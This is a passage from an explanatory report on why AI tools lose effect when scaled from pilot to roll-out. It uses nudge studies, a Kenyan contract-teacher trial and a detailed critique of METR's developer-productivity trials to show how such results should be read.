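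In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, or about 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, such as the academic studies' greater use of face-to-face contact, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. The 2020 version had concluded that selective publication could explain the whole difference, so the exact share depends on the statistical model. The two samples tested different nudges, so the study doesn't follow any single nudge from pilot to roll-out. It is still strong evidence that a large apparent drop can come mostly from an inflated original estimate.

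Companies can reproduce this problem internally if only the departments with successful AI pilots report their results. A register of every pilot, including the failures, would prevent that. It would also give the company a prior from its own experience, with the average and spread of results for tools of the same kind.

### One teaching programme under two managers

A study in Kenya shows a real loss more clearly, because a charity and the government ran the same programme. Earlier charity-run trials had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved children's learning. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same result. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got money for a contract teacher through the charity World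 Vision, another got it through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher. The contracts were identical, and the programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011.

The table combines their results with figures from J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*. Test score gains are in standard deviations.

| | Charity | Government |
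|---|---|---|
| Gain in scores, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gain in scores, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Schools that ever hired a teacher | 86% | 88% |
| Months with a teacher, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teacher attendance | 72.7% | 62.8% |
| Salary delays | 2 months | 3 months |
| Schools that had a monitoring visit | 96.1% | 85% |

The main result is that the charity's teachers improved learning and the government's didn't, but the gap is large only after adjusting for earlier scores. The government's schools happened to start with higher scores, so similar final scores meant their pupils had made less progress. Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random assignment, which makes the adjustment reasonable. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.35, so its size is quite uncertain.

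Politics may explain part of it, though Bold and colleagues describe this explanation as tentative. In October 2010, before the trial had finished, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and the government agreed in September 2011. A small pilot would not have provoked such a dispute. Contract teachers are supposed to work harder because they could lose their jobs, but according to J-PAL, those in the government group were less likely to believe that their contracts depended on their performance. Late pay may also have mattered, since scores improved less where the delays were longer.

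Both groups had the same number of schools, so the trial compares two managers during a national expansion, not a small programme with a large one. A company could test an AI assistant the same way, by giving it to all its offices and randomly assigning half to get support from the supplier's team and the other half from its own IT department. If the assistant helped only in the offices with the supplier's support, replacing the model would be the wrong response.

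The government's national expansion also left out the features that had worked best in the trial. Schools gained 0.4 standard deviations when teachers got the higher of two salaries and school committees had training in supervising them, though this figure is imprecise because only 16 schools had this combination.

### Could AI gain voltage instead?

In *The dynamic sustainability framework*, Chambers, Glasgow and Stange (2013) reject the idea that programmes should be expected to decline. They argue that nobody can perfect a health programme before putting it into use, because trials cover only a small range of patients and clinics. They think staff should keep adjusting the programme as they learn what works, so that its benefit holds steady or grows, and that anyone who treats decline as normal will miss chances to improve. "Voltage drop is NOT inevitable", they write, and they point to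 software, where people expect each release to be better than the last.

Their argument is persuasive as advice, but it is a set of proposals for testing and doesn't show how often programmes improve. It is also compatible with an initial drop, since a tool can lose half its benefit on the day of the roll-out and regain it over the following year.

Like other software, and unlike a company's best teacher, an AI model can be copied exactly, so a company can run the same model in its thousandth office as in its first. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recommend using technology where possible to keep delivery faithful as a programme grows. Suppliers also release better models and harnesses, sometimes between a pilot and its roll-out. But a pilot's support engineers, clean data and willing users are much harder to copy.

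These two effects can mask each other. Suppose a company pilots an assistant with one model and rolls it out with a better one. The table shows the true gain, in points, for each combination.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot conditions | 10 | 15 |
| Ordinary conditions | 4.2 | 6.3 |

The new model is better in both rows, but the company might conclude that it is worse because the gain falls from 10 points in the pilot to 6.3 after the roll-out. If the new model were good enough to add 10 points under ordinary conditions, the company would see no drop and might never learn how much it was losing through poor support. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conditions, the company could keep the old model for a random share of staff during the roll-out and give a few teams pilot conditions with the new one.

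The ideal evidence would follow one AI tool from its pilot into general use, with a randomised comparison at both stages. Such studies are still hard to find, though the two Nairobi trials come fairly close. During the first trial, the reduction in treatment errors grew, which fits the view of Chambers and colleagues, though chance may have played a part. But the later trial mainly measured patients' health, so it can't show how much of that reduction survived, and both trials took place in the same small network of clinics. For now, a company has no sound basis for assuming that an AI tool will do better or worse overall after its pilot.

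### Piloting under the conditions of the roll-out

List's main advice is to find out about these losses during the pilot. He calls this "Option C" thinking, and it adds to the usual A/B test of a programme against no programme. In the simplest form, according to VoxDev, researchers test the best-case version alongside one that could run at scale. List wants the scalable version to have average staff, participants typical of the whole population, and realistic costs.

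For an AI pilot, the company could draw 600 people at random from its whole staff, including those who dislike AI, and divide them into three groups of 200. One group would work as before. The other two would get the same model in different conditions:

| | Best case | Roll-out version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Tuned by hand for each team | One standard set |
| Support | An engineer on call | The ordinary helpdesk |
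| Training | Half a day in person | A 20-minute video |
| Data | Cleaned before the pilot | As staff normally find it |
| Computing | High reasoning effort, no spending limit | What the company can afford for everyone |

Suppose the best-case group gains 10 points over the people without the assistant and the roll-out group gains 4.2. The company should base its decision to buy on the 4.2. The 5.8-point difference estimates how much the extra help adds, and the company can compare that with the cost of providing the help everywhere. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, each of these differences has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough for a rough decision.

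A company with money for only one AI group has reason to test the best-case version rather than the roll-out version, because this guards against a type III error, such as rejecting a good tool for a delivery fault that would be cheap to fix. A follow-up test could then add one kind of help at a time. List gives the hypothetical example of a preschool programme that gets 80% of its effect from weekly home visits, at 40% of the cost of daily sessions in a centre. Clean data might likewise provide most of an AI assistant's benefit, in which case the company could avoid paying for engineers.

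A pilot with 400 users spread across a large company still can't show what happens when everybody has the assistant. The backlog of contracts waiting for sign-off would appear only when most of an office used it. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect again during the roll-out, preferably with another experiment. The company could choose at random which six of its twelve offices get the assistant in January, and give it to the others in April. The difference between the two groups before April would reflect any delays at sign-off. With only twelve offices the estimate would be imprecise, so the company should also count the contracts waiting in each office every week.

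## Judging a published study: the METR developer trial as an example

A company that can't run its own pilot has to rely on published studies. One of the most widely quoted is a trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were free to use AI. To tell whether this result reflects the models' capability, a reader needs to know what METR compared, which configuration the developers had, whether they used it, which part of the setup could have caused the result, whom the result describes and what would change it.

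### What METR compared

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to open-source projects (software whose code is public). Each developer listed real jobs in their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. For nearly every job, METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours per job.

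Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this by fixing the list of jobs before the coin flip and measuring time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The estimate of S was 0.19, or 19% more time with AI. METR (2026) gives the interval as 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, so the researchers adjusted for that. The adjustment is legitimate because the developers made the forecasts before the coin flip. Three other regressions gave similar results.

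The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measure covers the developer's own time but not the time colleagues spent reviewing the work, which could matter. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI agents raised coding productivity but also lengthened reviews, so part of the gain never reached the firms' software output.

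### Which configuration they had

Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Goedecke praises the use of these models in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, because many studies of AI rely on much older ones.

Becker and colleagues name the models but not the version of Cursor, which was changing quickly. Domenic, a participant who maintains a browser engine called jsdom, says Cursor's agent mode, in which the model searches and edits files by itself, became the default only on 19 February 2025. He switched between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an "auto" setting that he thinks meant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he wrote no project-specific rules for the agent. "Cursor with Claude" is a fair summary of what most participants used, but it doesn't give enough detail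 to reconstruct the configuration.

### Whether they used it, and how well

METR trained each developer in a half-hour call, until they could get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and undo it. Researchers later emailed tips to developers who were missing easy improvements. In a sample of screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI in about 16% of the jobs where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 recordings where it was banned. The sample favoured short recordings, so these rates are approximate, but developers clearly used AI in most of the jobs where they could.

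Critics have focused on the developers' skill with AI tools. Although 93% had used AI chat tools before, only 44% had used Cursor, so the trial may have measured beginners. Becker and colleagues reply that developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI also made little difference.

METR did find a speed-up of about 25% among developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but only one developer was in that group. After publication, a second developer reported having misstated their experience, which was over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks moves the group's estimated speed-up to roughly zero.

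Domenic, who was new to agent mode himself, doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown, because he found the tool easy to learn. But learning which jobs to hand over takes months, even if the controls take only half an hour. Becker and colleagues accept that much more experience might produce a speed-up, and Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, still treats the question as open.

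### Which part could have caused the slowdown

METR randomised permission to use AI, so the 19% slowdown is the effect of a package that includes the model, the editor, the training and the developers' own choices about when to use AI. Because METR didn't assign anyone to a different model or harness, the trial can't show whether a better model, or the same model in a better harness, would have removed the slowdown.

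Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it wasn't helping.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and spent about 9% of their time on jobs with AI checking and cleaning up its work.
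- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

The evidence comes from interviews, recordings and comparisons between subgroups, not from random assignment, and the researchers call it speculative. They found evidence against six other explanations and couldn't settle the remaining ten.

Domenic describes two failures that show why the parts are hard to separate. He wanted the agent to follow official web standards, which are published as web pages, but pasting in a link didn't give the model the text in a form it could use well. A better tool could fix that. Gemini also added a constant that the standard didn't contain, because older parts of the standard had similar ones, and kept arguing for it after he corrected it. That looks like a fault in the model. The trial's total includes the time he lost to both failures, without distinguishing between them.

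The models were more capable than a reader might infer from the 19% slowdown. In preliminary tests, METR found that autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of the same projects, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A model can therefore do most of a job and still slow an expert down, if finishing its work takes longer than doing the job from scratch.

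Becker adds that METR puts considerable effort and computing into getting the best performance from a model, and that Cursor may not have done this as well at the time. METR later compared harnesses and found no significant advantage for commercial products, but this doesn't settle the question because the agents in that comparison worked without users.

### Whom the result describes

On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code. The projects also had strict standards for new contributions. Critics object that most programming isn't like this, and METR agrees. It chose experts because earlier research had mostly found larger gains among less experienced workers. In the trial, AI seemed to slow developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. AI may therefore help more when developers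 are new to the code, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects.

The jobs were also smaller than usual, because METR asked developers to split anything likely to take more than two hours. The jobs didn't include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs.

The study included many tasks but few developers. The published confidence interval mainly reflects chance in which tasks were assigned to AI, and doesn't account for chance in which developers joined. When the researchers accounted for both, the interval became somewhat wider. Because the lower end of the published interval is only 2%, even a little widening could extend it to zero. A quarter of the developers appeared to be faster with AI, although the estimates for individuals are very uncertain.

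Becker answers that a small study should change people's beliefs only modestly, and that METR was planning larger ones. He also considers whether paying developers $150 an hour gave them a reason to work slowly. He saw no convincing sign in the recordings that they did, and slow work would have affected both conditions equally unless developers dawdled more when they had AI.

### How the limits disappeared from the headlines

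Becker and colleagues list six conclusions that they say their evidence doesn't support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers, that future systems won't help in the same setting, and that nobody could get better results from the existing tools.

Fortune reported that "the technology slowed them down", which is accurate if "them" means the experienced engineers in the trial. The title of Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), "AI coding cuts developers' efficiency by 19%", drops that restriction, although the article itself mentions experienced open-source developers. It appeared in July 2026, more than a year after most of the work in the trial. The title's percentage is also wrong, because someone who takes 19% longer over each job does about 16% less per hour (1 / 1.19 = 0.84).

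METR had anticipated this. METR (2025) explains that its staff considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust message than "AI slows down developers". But they worried that playing down the slowdown would let their own beliefs about AI shape the message, so they focused the title of their main graph on the slowdown and added as much context as would fit. That was a reasonable choice, but the context was the easiest part for others to leave out.

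### What changed when METR tried again

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. Negative numbers mean jobs took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
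|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial missed many of the developers and tasks that AI probably helped most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

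Suppose a developer has 20 equally long jobs, and AI saves half the time on ten of them and no time on the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer keeps five of the jobs where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 17%, however carefully METR randomises the other 15.

The measurements were also less reliable. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a job took. One developer finished none of the jobs on which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of its size.

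The shift among the original developers, from +19% to −18%, is still large. By a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, a shift at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. But it can't all be attributed to better models, because the harnesses, the developers' experience, the tasks and the pay had also changed, and six of the original developers were missing.

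Readers have misreported this result in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had switched from a slowdown to a speed-up. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" may have contributed, since a hurried reader could take it for a slowdown.

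METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The first trial is a good reason not to use these self-reports as a measure of time saved.

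A newer experiment, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), comes closer to isolating the model. METR asked every participant to make the same model-training program run faster, and randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants had no AI-free condition to avoid and couldn't hold back jobs. If both groups had the same harness, the difference is the effect of swapping the model for people doing that job. The experiment can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and results from one pilot task are weak evidence about other tasks.

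### Four claims about the 2025 result

| Claim | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "These developers overestimated how much time AI was saving them." | Strong | They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, while even the most favourable end of the measured interval was a 2% increase. |
| "Access to early-2025 AI tools made these developers slower on their own projects." | Moderate | METR assigned access at random and several ways of measuring time agreed, but the interval nearly reaches zero. |
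| "AI slowed them down because they knew their large projects so well." | Weak | Interviews and subgroup comparisons point this way, but METR didn't randomise familiarity or project size. |
| "AI models slow software developers down." | None | METR studied 16 unusually experienced people and never varied the model or harness separately. Its researchers explicitly reject the generalisation. |
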